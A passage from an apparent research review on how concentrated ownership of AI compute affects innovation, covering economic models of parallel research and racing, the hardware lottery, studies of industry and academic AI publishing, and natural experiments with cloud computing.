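Renting from a rival creates two problems that the models above leave out. The first is that the supplier might raise its price after a customer's research succeeds. Suppose a project costs $30 million and has a 50% chance of earning $100 million. The developer's expected gain is $20 million. But if the developer expects the supplier to take half of the $100 million through higher prices, it expects to lose $5 million and won't start the project. A fixed-price contract removes the problem for as long as it lasts, and so does a second supplier with spare capacity.

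A supplier might also refuse to rent chips to a rival. If it earns $20 million from the rival's rent, it will keep renting to them when refusing would earn its own laboratory an extra $15 million, but stop when refusing would earn an extra $25 million. If the rival can rent the same chips elsewhere, the supplier gains nothing by refusing and loses the $20 million. The number of alternative suppliers therefore matters more to a developer than the size of any one of them.

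Arrow thought that invention depended more on individual talent than on the firm, and that renting out the necessary equipment would allow research contracts with a much wider variety of people. Cloud computing can serve this purpose even when few companies own the machines, as long as outsiders can afford the rent and rely on the terms.

### Parallel research

Concentration could also change which ideas anyone tries. The economist Richard Nelson studied this question for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommends running several projects at once when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

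*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reproduces an example from Nelson's 1961 article on parallel R&D. A prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The developer builds one or more prototypes and completes the best.

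| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype saves more than it costs, because it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes at once is the best of the parallel strategies. Nelson compared only parallel strategies. Scherer added the strategy in the bottom row, in which the developer drops a poor design and tries another. That strategy is the cheapest but also the slowest, so the case for working in parallel gets stronger as the result becomes more valuable.

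Nelson used the model to defend independent, competing efforts against the charge of waste. But a single owner can also run parallel projects. During the Second World War, the US government backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb and took four of them into production. Arrow argued that research should begin with a wide variety of studies and narrow as evidence accumulates, with each decision using everything learned so far. Competing firms are better placed to supply that variety, but they keep their results secret from each other, while a single organisation can pass results between its teams.

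Competition doesn't guarantee variety either. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), Dasgupta and Maskin observe that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge. Rivals may therefore all choose the same approach.

### Illustration: sixteen units of compute

Suppose researchers in a field have sixteen units of compute and want at least one breakthrough. They can give all the units to one project or split them. If a project's chance of success is 0.1 times the square root of its compute, one project with all sixteen units has a 40% chance. Sixteen independent projects with one unit each have a 10% chance apiece, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 81%. Other assumptions give very different answers.

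| Assumption | One project | Two projects | Sixteen projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance grows with the square root of compute; ideas are independent | 40% | 49% | 81% |
| Chance grows in proportion to compute; ideas are independent | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| Chance grows with the square root; all projects try the same idea and succeed or fail together | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| A project needs eight units for a 30% chance, and more do not help; ideas are independent | 30% | 51% | 0% |

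In the top row, splitting the compute raises the chance of at least one success because a project's first unit adds more than its sixteenth. When returns are proportional, splitting slightly lowers that chance because some of the small projects succeed together. With a threshold of eight units, sixteen small projects achieve nothing, and the best arrangement is between full centralisation and full dispersal.

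The independence of the laboratories' ideas matters as much as the returns to scale. Under the square-root rule, if the sixteen laboratories pursue only four different ideas, the chance of success is 34%, lower than for a single large project. They need at least five different ideas to beat it.

The figures depend on how the field divides its compute among projects, not on who owns it. A company that owns all sixteen units and lets sixteen teams choose freely also has an 81% chance. The case for dispersed ownership therefore also assumes that separate owners will try ideas that one company's managers would reject.

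### Races toward easy projects

More rivals can also lead firms to choose worse projects. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two ways firms misdirect their effort. Firms race to finish easy projects of lower value, and they favour difficult inventions that let them keep more of the value.

*Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2020) gives a simple case of racing, illustrated here with added figures. One project takes a year and is worth $90 million today, while another gives an immediate result worth $20 million. Whichever comes first makes the other worthless. A single firm chooses the $90 million project. If four equal rivals all work on it, each can expect $22.5 million, so none gains by switching to the quick project. With a fifth rival, the expected share falls to $18 million, and a firm does better by taking the quick $20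 million, which leaves society with $20 million instead of $90 million.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) uses a fuller model, in which discoveries arrive at random and an invention keeps some value when it comes second. The paper applies the model to drug research in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In the socially optimal allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds, instead of on other treatments and existing drugs. But when the model let firms earn the full social value of their inventions, only a small part of the vaccine shortfall remained. Racing therefore contributed to the shortfall, but most of it arose because vaccine makers could not capture enough of the benefit.

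These results favour concentration only if the single firm knows which project is better. In Nelson's example nobody knows, and making many efforts is valuable because it helps to find out. Firms also race only when their projects are substitutes for each other. If a quick improvement to an existing model leaves demand for a new kind of model intact, a firm that pursues the improvement does its rivals little harm.

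Competition can push firms toward more difficult work. *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes* models firms that choose between the technological frontier and a niche. Setbacks at the frontier drive firms into niches, and competition drives them back when the niches become crowded. If results at the frontier are too disappointing, this cycle can stop.

The other distortion that Bryan and Lemus describe may suit large owners particularly well. A company with a giant cluster could prefer methods that need one, because fewer rivals can copy the result. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu argues more broadly that differences in profit margins, and in costs and benefits that fall on others, can push innovation systematically in the wrong direction. Rough estimates suggest that the distortion is substantial. Suppose one invention is worth $150 million to society and would earn its owner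 $30 million, while another is worth $100 million and would earn $60 million. A company would choose the second whether it has no rivals or ten. Concentration matters here only if it changes how much of each benefit the company can keep.

### The hardware lottery

Existing hardware can also determine which ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that runs badly on current machines looks like a failure, which can delay progress. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it more expensive to pursue ideas outside the mainstream.

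Suppose an established method needs 100 units of calculation and runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed. A new method needs only 70 units, but its operations suit the chip badly, so it runs at 20% of peak speed. The established method takes 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 units of time, and the new one takes 70 ÷ 0.2 = 350. A researcher who compares results after equal time on the same chips will probably drop the new method, even though it needs 30% less calculation.

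*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed progress, by drawing effort to methods that current machines run well. Deep learning advanced this way after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, showed what graphics chips could do for neural networks. The paper warns that chips built around the transformer, the design behind most large language models, could now hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

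*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which helps create a market for them. It gives the example of hardware for sparse calculations, which skip numbers equal to zero. A chip designer is more likely to respond to a customer that buys a million chips than to one that buys a hundred, so large AI companies have more of this influence than universities.

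The relevant kind of concentration here is in chip design. If a thousand laboratories each own the same Nvidia chip, ownership is dispersed, but the hardware favours the same methods in all of them. More kinds of method would get a fair trial if three companies owned everything but each designed a different chip. A company with its own chip team could also build a machine for an unusual idea. It could just as easily tune each new chip to the model it already sells, which would make it more expensive to move to a different approach later.

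### Models of the AI industry

In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) analyse the market for foundation models, which are large AI models that serve many purposes. They find fierce competition among the leading companies, but also economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market later. Economies of scope arise when the same compute, data and staff can serve several products.

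The two findings are compatible. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering each batch of requests costs $1. A company that serves 100 million batches has an average cost of $11 a batch, and one that serves a billion has an average cost of $2. Once two companies have trained similar models, each can gain customers by undercutting the other until the price falls to $1, where neither recovers its $1 billion. Fierce competition can therefore lead to concentration, unless the models differ enough for each company to keep some customers at a higher price.

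Korinek and Vipra focus on two risks. One is market tipping, in which a company's lead attracts customers and resources that extend the lead. The other is vertical integration, in which an AI developer merges with its suppliers or with companies that sell to consumers. According to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of the study, developers will have growing reasons to integrate with chipmakers and data owners. Integration would stop a supplier from raising its price after the developer succeeds, since both would belong to the same company. It would also give that company more reason to refuse chips to other developers.

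Compute is only one source of market power. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans distinguishes three linked markets: one for training data, one for the data a model receives in use, and one for its predictions. A company that owns many chips could still depend on others for data.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better chips and algorithms. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including the largest investors, gets better performance from a given budget (the performance effect).

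Suppose three developers have yearly budgets of 100, 25 and 5, and a particular capability needs 100 units of compute. Each unit of budget initially provides one unit of compute, and that amount doubles every year. The largest developer has the capability at once, the middle one reaches it after two years, and the smallest after a little more than four. When the middle developer catches up on that capability, the largest has 400 units of compute, still four times as much.

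Whether a fourfold lead in compute produces a growing lead in performance depends on how performance scales with compute. If performance rises by one point with each doubling of compute, the largest developer stays two points ahead of the middle one. If it rises with the square root of compute, the lead grows from 5 points to 10 over the two years. If it reaches a ceiling, as it can for a task with a right answer, the lead eventually disappears. The example assumes that all developers get the same efficiency gains. Secret methods, or methods that work only on very large clusters, would favour the largest developer further.

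### Predictions that data could test

Arrow and Schumpeter disagree about what happens when a dominant company loses its protection, for instance when a court makes it license its patents. If Arrow's replacement effect is strong, total innovation should rise, with the largest proportional gains in minor improvements. If Schumpeter was right, the company should cut its research and outsiders should not make up the difference. Aghion and colleagues predict that the effect varies by industry, with more competition helping most where firms are close to each other technologically and least where followers are far behind. Antitrust cases offer some evidence on this.

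If suppliers raise their prices after a developer succeeds, then among developers who own no chips, those with long contracts or several suppliers should start more long-term projects than similar developers who depend on one supplier from month to month.

Researchers can use records of research topics to distinguish between three explanations for why research narrows. If the hardware lottery is responsible, topics should shift when a new type of chip arrives, even if the owners stay the same. If racing is responsible, projects should become shorter as more rivals enter a field, and small firms should switch to quick projects before large ones do, because they are less likely to win a long race. If concentrated ownership is responsible, the variety of topics should fall as the largest owners' share of computing rises, even when everyone uses the same chips.

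Experiments that vary compute directly can show which row of the sixteen-unit table best fits a given kind of research. The best fit could differ between stages of the same project, because small runs may be enough to find a promising method, but only a large run can show that it still works at full scale.

If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year and everyone shares the gain, the access effect should let a smaller developer match the leader's past results after log(budget ratio) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain) years. If efficiency doubles yearly, the delay is two years for a budget ratio of 4 and three years for a ratio of 8. The delay should lengthen if the largest companies' budgets keep growing faster than everyone else's. If it shortened despite that growth, this would suggest that smaller developers are gaining from something other than their own compute, such as copying.

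## Studies of research output: who publishes and on what

Researchers need records of what people with more and less compute worked on to test theories about how concentration affects the choice of topics. Published papers and models are the largest record of this, but few authors state how much compute they had. Most studies therefore compare companies with universities, or highly ranked universities with the rest. These comparisons are only a loose test of the effect of centralised compute, because industry's share of research would also rise if a hundred small companies each published one more paper.

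### Conference papers before and after 2012

For *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered fields that deep learning transformed, such as computer vision and language processing. The other 47 covered subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing. They divided the period at 2012, when AlexNet's victory in an image-recognition contest surprised the field, so laboratories are unlikely to have prepared for it.

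The study forecasts how many papers each group would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. The method, generalised synthetic control, finds trends that the 47 other conferences shared, measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012, and projects that relationship forward. It also adjusts for the size of each conference. Suppose, as a simplified example, that before 2012 firms consistently published twice as many papers at an AI conference as at comparable conferences. If they later average 15 papers at the comparable conferences, the forecast for the AI conference is 30. If they actually publish 75 there, the estimated effect of deep learning is 45 additional papers.

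The table gives the average effect in papers per AI conference per year. The first column of figures counts a paper once for every group with an author on it, and the second divides the credit among the authors.

| Group | Whole papers | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 very large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40.2 | +18.3 |
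| Ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Firms and elite universities gained largely by working together. Papers written only by firms rose by 8 per conference, while papers firms wrote with universities rose by 41, and 26 of those had an author from a top-50 university. Counting whole papers credits both partners in full, which is why the gains are much smaller in the second column.

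Ahmed and Wahed also ran the method on software engineering conferences, and on the AI conferences with a false date of 2009. Neither test showed a significant effect. Results for universities ranked 201–300 were similar when they used two other university rankings, but with one of those rankings the loss for universities ranked 301–500 was not significant.

The paper concludes that firms and elite universities crowded out the others. But the forecast takes the size of each conference as given, so a shortfall of 14 papers means 14 fewer than expected at a conference of that size. A university could have such a shortfall even if it published more papers every year. The paper acknowledges that its estimate of the gains for firms may be too high. If companies moved researchers into AI from other fields, they would have published fewer papers at the 47 comparison conferences, which would make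 the forecast for their AI papers too low.

The evidence that compute caused the change is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed used OpenAI's yearly estimate of the compute used for the best-known models. After 2012, a one-standard-deviation increase in this estimate was associated with 29 more papers per conference from firms, but only 4 more from top-50 universities. Because the estimate has a single value each year for the whole field, anything else that rose in the same years, such as salaries or the size of datasets, would produce much the same result. The words in abstracts are more direct evidence. At one large conference, technology companies wrote more about deep learning, while universities ranked 301–500 wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation.

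### The compute divide in models and hardware

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found a larger shift from universities to industry in models than in papers. From a list of about 650 notable machine learning models, they selected those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. Universities produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams produced about 81% in 2022. Models can qualify for the list by being widely used, which could favour companies, so the researchers left out models that qualified only in this way.

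The study also examined a random sample of papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. But the two groups overlapped, and only about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. Of the 519 papers sampled, only 109 gave enough detail to estimate the compute used in training.

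Besiroglu and colleagues found that, across 25 machine learning topics and about 1.2 million publications, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language processing the fall was 2.43%. The word list includes "size", "memory" and "engineering", which also appear in papers that need little compute, though the researchers found a similar pattern with other lists. The correlation doesn't show whether the rise in compute came before the fall in academic share, since companies may enter a topic because it is profitable and then make it more compute-intensive.

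Academics also adapted by studying models that companies had released, such as BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Those researchers avoided the cost of training a large model, but a company had chosen the model they studied.

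### Industry's share from 2000 to 2026

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives some of the most widely quoted figures on industry's rise, but those figures end between 2020 and 2022. Four other sources add to or update them. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) tracks who funded conference papers. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, report where new PhDs go in arguing for more public funding. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable models by who made them.

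| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% in 2000, 38% in 2020 | Lower in 2024 than at the 2018–2021 peak | Brookings; Coakley and colleagues |
| Papers at top AI conferences with industry funding | 0.6% in 1998, 11% in 2020 | 9% in 2022 | *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* |
| New AI PhDs who go into industry | 21% in 2004, 41% in 2011 | 71% in 2022 | Brookings; Taufer and colleagues |
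| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, by industry alone or with universities | 26% in 2013 | 90% in 2022 | Brookings |
| Largest AI models made by industry | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 | Brookings |
| Notable AI models made by industry alone | Rose steadily over the past decade | 92% in 2025 | Stanford HAI |

Industry's share of papers has therefore fallen from its peak while its share of notable models remains very high. Companies could have lost share while publishing far more papers, because the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that the number of company-only AI papers posted online before peer review kept growing from 2021 to 2025.

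Of the 95 notable models in 2025, companies made 87, a university made one, universities and companies jointly made five, and other organisations made two. The list is hand-picked, so it is not a census. Although companies made most of the models, no small group of them dominated. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for all the organisations listed is roughly 900, well below the figure for cloud revenue. The count weights every model equally, however much compute it took, so it probably understates concentration at the frontier.

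### Measuring the variety of topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. They used software to group words in the abstracts into topics based on which words appeared together. After removing generic or unclear topics, they had about 560, and they described each paper as a mixture of these.

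It then measured diversity in three ways. The first, balance, is how evenly papers are spread among topics, measured for example by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The second, the Rao–Stirling index, also considers how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results:

Diversity = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* *p<sub>j</sub>* *d<sub>ij</sub>*

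Here *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>* are the two topics' shares, and *d<sub>ij</sub>* is larger when they seldom appear in the same paper. The third measure, Weitzman's, adds up distances and ignores how many papers each topic has. An invented field with only two topics shows how the three can disagree:

| Field | Herfindahl–Hirschman index (lower is more diverse) | Rao–Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
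| Half the papers on each of two similar topics (distance 0.2) | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Half on each of two very different topics (distance 0.8) | 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 99% on one and 1% on the other (distance 0.8) | 9,802 | 0.016 | 0.8 |

By the first two measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and then mostly levelled off. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues changed the definition of an AI paper, used different topic software, or sampled the same number of papers from each year. "Stagnation" describes the findings better than the "narrowing" in the title, since only some versions of the analysis showed a decline.

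The study compared companies with everyone else by repeatedly drawing 1,000 papers published after 2015 from each group. Papers with a company author were less diverse on every version of every measure. Differences between individual organisations were much less certain. Among 188 organisations, after allowing for how much each published, companies were less diverse in eight of nine comparisons, but only two of the differences were more than twice their standard error. Both results can be true if companies resemble each other, because papers from ten similar companies are little more diverse than papers from one. The least diverse organisations included leading universities (MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley) as well as Google and Microsoft.

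Companies wrote relatively more about language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of graphics chips, while academics wrote more about medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, law and ethics. Compute may explain some of the difference, but a university with a medical school would probably study medical scans however much compute it had.

Companies took part in less than a fifth of the research, so their own choice of topics could narrow the field only slightly. They could have more effect by influencing other researchers. Papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. They still received about twice as many after adjusting for year, number of institutions and topic. Klinger and colleagues did not test whether researchers who cited or worked with companies then changed topics.

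Companies' share of AI research rose between 2012 and 2017, while the variety of topics was also growing, so the timing doesn't fit a simple account in which concentration reduces variety. Deep learning at first gave researchers new problems to work on. Under the hardware lottery hypothesis, we would expect a shift toward vision and language after graphics chips proved useful, whoever owned the chips.

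More recent studies cover parts of the same question. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* found that machine learning was the largest of the specialised categories throughout 2021–2025, with 9,747 papers in 2025. Language overtook vision in 2023, and in 2025 they had 6,883 and 6,573 papers respectively. Categories this broad can't show whether variety has fallen within them, because a thousand papers on one language model count the same as a thousand on different approaches. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* found that papers funded by large technology companies were more insular and more biased towards recent work. This is consistent with a narrower outlook, but the study measured citations, not topics.

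Joint research between industry and academia has also grown markedly since about 2010, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which found that Alibaba overtook Microsoft's Asian laboratory as the most frequent industry partner in 2019. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the share of computer vision papers with an industry partner rose rapidly between 2020 and 2024. Studies that divide papers into "company" and "university" groups therefore include a growing number that belong to both.

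### The chips that researchers can get

Records from shared computing centres give more direct evidence of whether academics lack chips or don't want more, which comparisons of output can't show. Brookings reports that academic demand for graphics chips on Canada's national research platform rose 25-fold from 2013, and that in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. Some of the unmet demand may be inflated, since researchers who expect a cut have reason to ask for more than they need. But even if they needed half of what they requested, the platform would have met only 40% of their needs.

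Papers also show which chips their authors used. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investor in AI companies, counts the chips named in open AI papers. Its 2026 figures combine counts up to 1 June with a projection for the rest of the year.

| Chip | Citations in 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 15,327 | Up 0.4% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 9,823 | Up 111% |
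| Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card | 6,557 | Up 9% |
| Apple chips | 998 | Up 35% |
| Nvidia Blackwell data centre chips | 902 | 4.5 times as many |
| AMD chips | 472 | Up 88% |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 213 | Up 56% |
| All chips tracked | 49,339 | Up 10.7% |

Published research runs mostly on older or cheaper hardware. The A100, two generations behind Blackwell, is still the most cited chip. Blackwell made up half of the world's peak computing capacity by mid-2026 but less than 2% of citations. This gap is partly due to the time researchers need to obtain a chip, use it and publish. Even citations of Blackwell's predecessors, the H100 and H200, were still doubling in 2026.

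Secrecy explains some of the remaining gap between share of compute and share of citations. Google's TPUs made up about 19% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but they can account for no more than about 6% of the citations, and the number of TPU citations fell by 7%. Google uses many TPUs for its own products, and the largest developers publish less of their best work. Researchers who use a model through an online service often don't know what chip it runs on. Citations also don't measure how many chips were used, so a student with one A100 counts the same as a laboratory with a thousand.

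Nvidia's chips account for about 91% of all citations, while its share of all AI compute sold was about 65%. By this measure, academics depend on Nvidia even more than the industry does.

### Other explanations for the divide

Companies pay researchers more than universities do, and they also own more chips. If a professor who writes ten papers a year moves to a company, those papers shift from the university's count to industry's, even if neither buys a chip. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 academics whom large firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The effects of salaries and compute are hard to separate, because a researcher may accept a job partly to use the company's machines. Canada's unmet demand for compute comes from researchers who stayed in academia, which suggests that hiring isn't the whole explanation.

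Data may matter more than compute for some topics. Companies hold records of what their customers read, buy and click on, which gives them an advantage in research on recommendations and advertising. A university with unlimited chips would still lack those records. Unequal access to data explains less in image recognition, where the 2012 ImageNet contest gave all entrants the same images.

Lower-ranked universities kept working on older methods and wrote more about the cost of computation. A shortage of chips or trained staff fits this pattern better than fashion alone, which could also have drawn researchers to deep learning whatever their resources. But new methods might just have reached those universities later.

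Companies' decisions to publish less have the opposite effect on the figures, making industry look smaller than it is. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted. Evidence from ordinary conference papers is mixed. Among 94 NeurIPS papers presenting new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, and estimated about 49% for all-industry teams. But Coakley and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found that since 2018 papers with an industry author have been better documented than academic ones. The two studies measured different things, since documentation includes details of hardware and experiments as well as code. A company may also carefully document what it publishes while keeping its most valuable work secret.

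Finally, researchers may have converged on deep learning because it works. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of conference articles and 173 notable models, which found that industry teams introduced more record-setting models and that their papers were more likely to be highly cited and to change the direction of later work. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of the variety in academic research may reflect habit or a lack of skills and equipment. Deep learning's success since 2020 makes its effectiveness a stronger explanation for the decline of older methods. But its effectiveness doesn't explain why companies wrote less about health or law, where researchers can also use deep learning.

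Each explanation probably accounts for part of the divide. The evidence that compute contributes is strongest for the largest models, which most universities could not have trained no matter how many talented people they kept. It is weakest for differences in topic, because companies' commercial interests alone could produce them.

### Why the studies say more about direction than pace

These studies can describe the direction of research fairly well, because a paper's abstract reveals its topic regardless of who funded the work. They show that companies and universities work on different topics and that low-ranked universities took up deep learning less. Establishing that compute caused these differences would require a natural experiment, and the unexpected rise of deep learning in 2012 is only partly one. Its estimated effect on the output of large technology companies was small at first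 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019, by which time much else about the field had changed.

The pace of progress is harder to judge because shares of output don't show the total. Suppose universities make 15 important advances a year. In one case, companies enter the field and add 30 more, which triples the pace. In another, they hire the people behind ten of the 15, who make the same ten advances at their new jobs, so the pace doesn't change. Industry's share is two-thirds in both cases.

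Paper counts are an unreliable measure of progress, since the tenfold growth of the leading conferences could reflect more researchers or smaller contributions as easily as faster progress. Citations measure attention, which a famous company attracts more easily. Benchmark records come closer to measuring progress, but they show who reached a result first, not how much later someone else would have reached it. If a company sets a record in March that a university would have set in April, the company gets all the credit for an advance it brought forward by a month.

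## Natural experiments: what followed when access or ownership changed

The best natural experiments on access and ownership predate the AI boom: the launch of Amazon's cloud, the spread of an early academic network, a price cut for satellite images and two US antitrust cases against the Bell telephone company. US limits on chip sales to China come closest to a test with AI compute, but they have produced little reliable evidence so far.

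### Difference-in-differences

When Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, starting a web company became much cheaper, but drug developers gained little. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, used this contrast to study US start-ups. In the industries that could benefit, about 375 start-ups a year received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2005, and more than 700 a year between 2006 and 2010. In other industries, the number rose from about 350 to 450.

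Funding grew 29% even where the cloud was of little use. At that rate, the first group would have reached about 480 start-ups a year without the cloud, so the cloud's estimated effect is about 220 of the 325 additional start-ups per year. A simple before-and-after comparison would give an effect of 325. Economists call the method used here difference-in-differences. It removes lasting differences between the two groups and any change that affects both equally.

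The method assumes that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the groups had parallel trends before the event, or repeat the calculation with a false date for it. The event must also not affect the comparison group. If investors had shifted money from drug developers to web companies, the gap between the groups would exaggerate the effect. Ewens and colleagues found no sign of such a shift.

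### Start-up funding after 2006

Ewens and colleagues studied 8,961 start-ups that received their first funding between 2002 and 2010. They chose eight industry groups that could benefit from the cloud, including software, retail and travel, based partly on how often company descriptions contained words such as "online" or "web". The table shows how these industries changed relative to the others.

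| Outcome | Relative change after 2005 |
|---|---|
| Size of the first funding round | 15–27% smaller |
| Total capital raised, three years after the first round | No difference |
| Chance that an investor joined the board | 14–21% lower |
| Rise in a start-up's value between its first and second rounds | 15–20% larger |

The cloud therefore made it cheaper to try an idea, but not to run a large business. Dropbox, for example, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015 and then moved them to its own machines to save money. The fall in first rounds is small compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold fall in the price of computing that the investor Marc Andreessen claimed for start-ups, partly because start-ups also have to pay staff. Some companies in the eight industry groups also had little use for the cloud, which makes the estimated fall smaller.

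Cheaper trials also changed which ideas received money. Suppose a start-up that passes its first test needs another $10 million and then has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million. Passing the test makes it worth $30 million to investors (40% of $100 million, minus $10 million). If the test costs $4 million, investors break even when the chance of passing is 13.3%. If it costs $2 million, they break even at 6.7%, so they can fund an idea with a 10% chance of passing.

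If the additional start-ups were long shots of this kind, more of them should fail, and the survivors should gain more in value because their success was a bigger surprise. Ewens and colleagues found both. The larger gains would be hard to explain if investors had simply accepted worse companies. Founders also became younger, and fewer had started a company before.

The results held when the researchers left out companies connected with mobile apps, or left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital. The main effects were no longer significant when they moved the launch date a year earlier or later, which supports 2006 as the turning point. Two of the three researchers advised and invested in a venture fund that supplied some of the data.

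The study measures funding, so it cannot show how many useful inventions followed. Most of the additional money went to ideas that investors could sort into good and bad with a cheap early test. Fields such as renewable energy and cancer treatment, where early tests cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share of investments, although the number of investments in them did not fall.

### Cloud use by young and old firms

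A firm that adopts the cloud may already be growing, so comparing users with non-users can mislead. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2025) addresses this problem by using the spread of fibre broadband in Britain between 2009 and 2014. Fibre made it practical to upload data to distant servers, but only near a telephone exchange. A connection 200 metres from the street cabinet could reach 80 megabits a second, compared with 17 at 2,000 metres. The locations of the exchanges had been chosen for historical reasons, some as early as the 19th century.

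The researchers used fibre as an instrument, meaning something that affects a firm's growth only by changing its cloud use. Suppose fibre raises the share of firms using the cloud by 10 percentage points and raises average employment by 4%. If all of that growth comes from the tenth of firms that switched, they must have grown by about 40%. The calculation also magnifies errors. If fibre added 1% to employment in some other way, the estimate would be 10 percentage points too high.

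Among firms that were ten years old or younger in 2008, cloud use raised employment by an estimated 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year. Over the study's seven years, that would make employment about 2.6 times as high. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so the absolute numbers are small. Older firms became somewhat more productive but did not grow significantly, and they closed some of their sites.

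Two checks support the view that cloud adoption explains the firms' growth. Firms more than a kilometre from their exchange, where fibre was hardly faster than older broadband, did not grow when fibre arrived. Fibre also didn't predict firms' use of most other digital tools, such as online sales. Still, the estimate applies only to firms that adopted the cloud because of fibre, and these probably had more to gain than most.

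Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, found a similar age pattern in more than 26,000 US manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. Among plants up to five years old, doubling spending on rented computing was associated with about 0.5% more sales, with other inputs held constant. Older plants showed almost no gain. Young plants that rented more were also somewhat less likely to close, although this result was only weakly significant. Those that owned more computer equipment were more likely to close. Renting helped most in industries with unpredictable demand, where a young plant risks buying machines it won't need.

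These figures are less clearly causal. For the average young plant, which spent $20,000 a year on rented computing and had sales of $30 million, another $20,000 of computing was associated with roughly $145,000 more in sales. Part of that large return may have come from something else, such as a new manager who rented more computing and also improved the plant in other ways. When Jin and McElheran used the number of nearby data service companies as an instrument, the estimate became more than fifty times larger, which is hard to believe. Their measure of rented computing also includes technical advice and training, and they could not separate out cloud services. The timing does suggest that the cloud mattered, because young plants gained significantly from renting only after 2009, when cloud services for businesses had matured.

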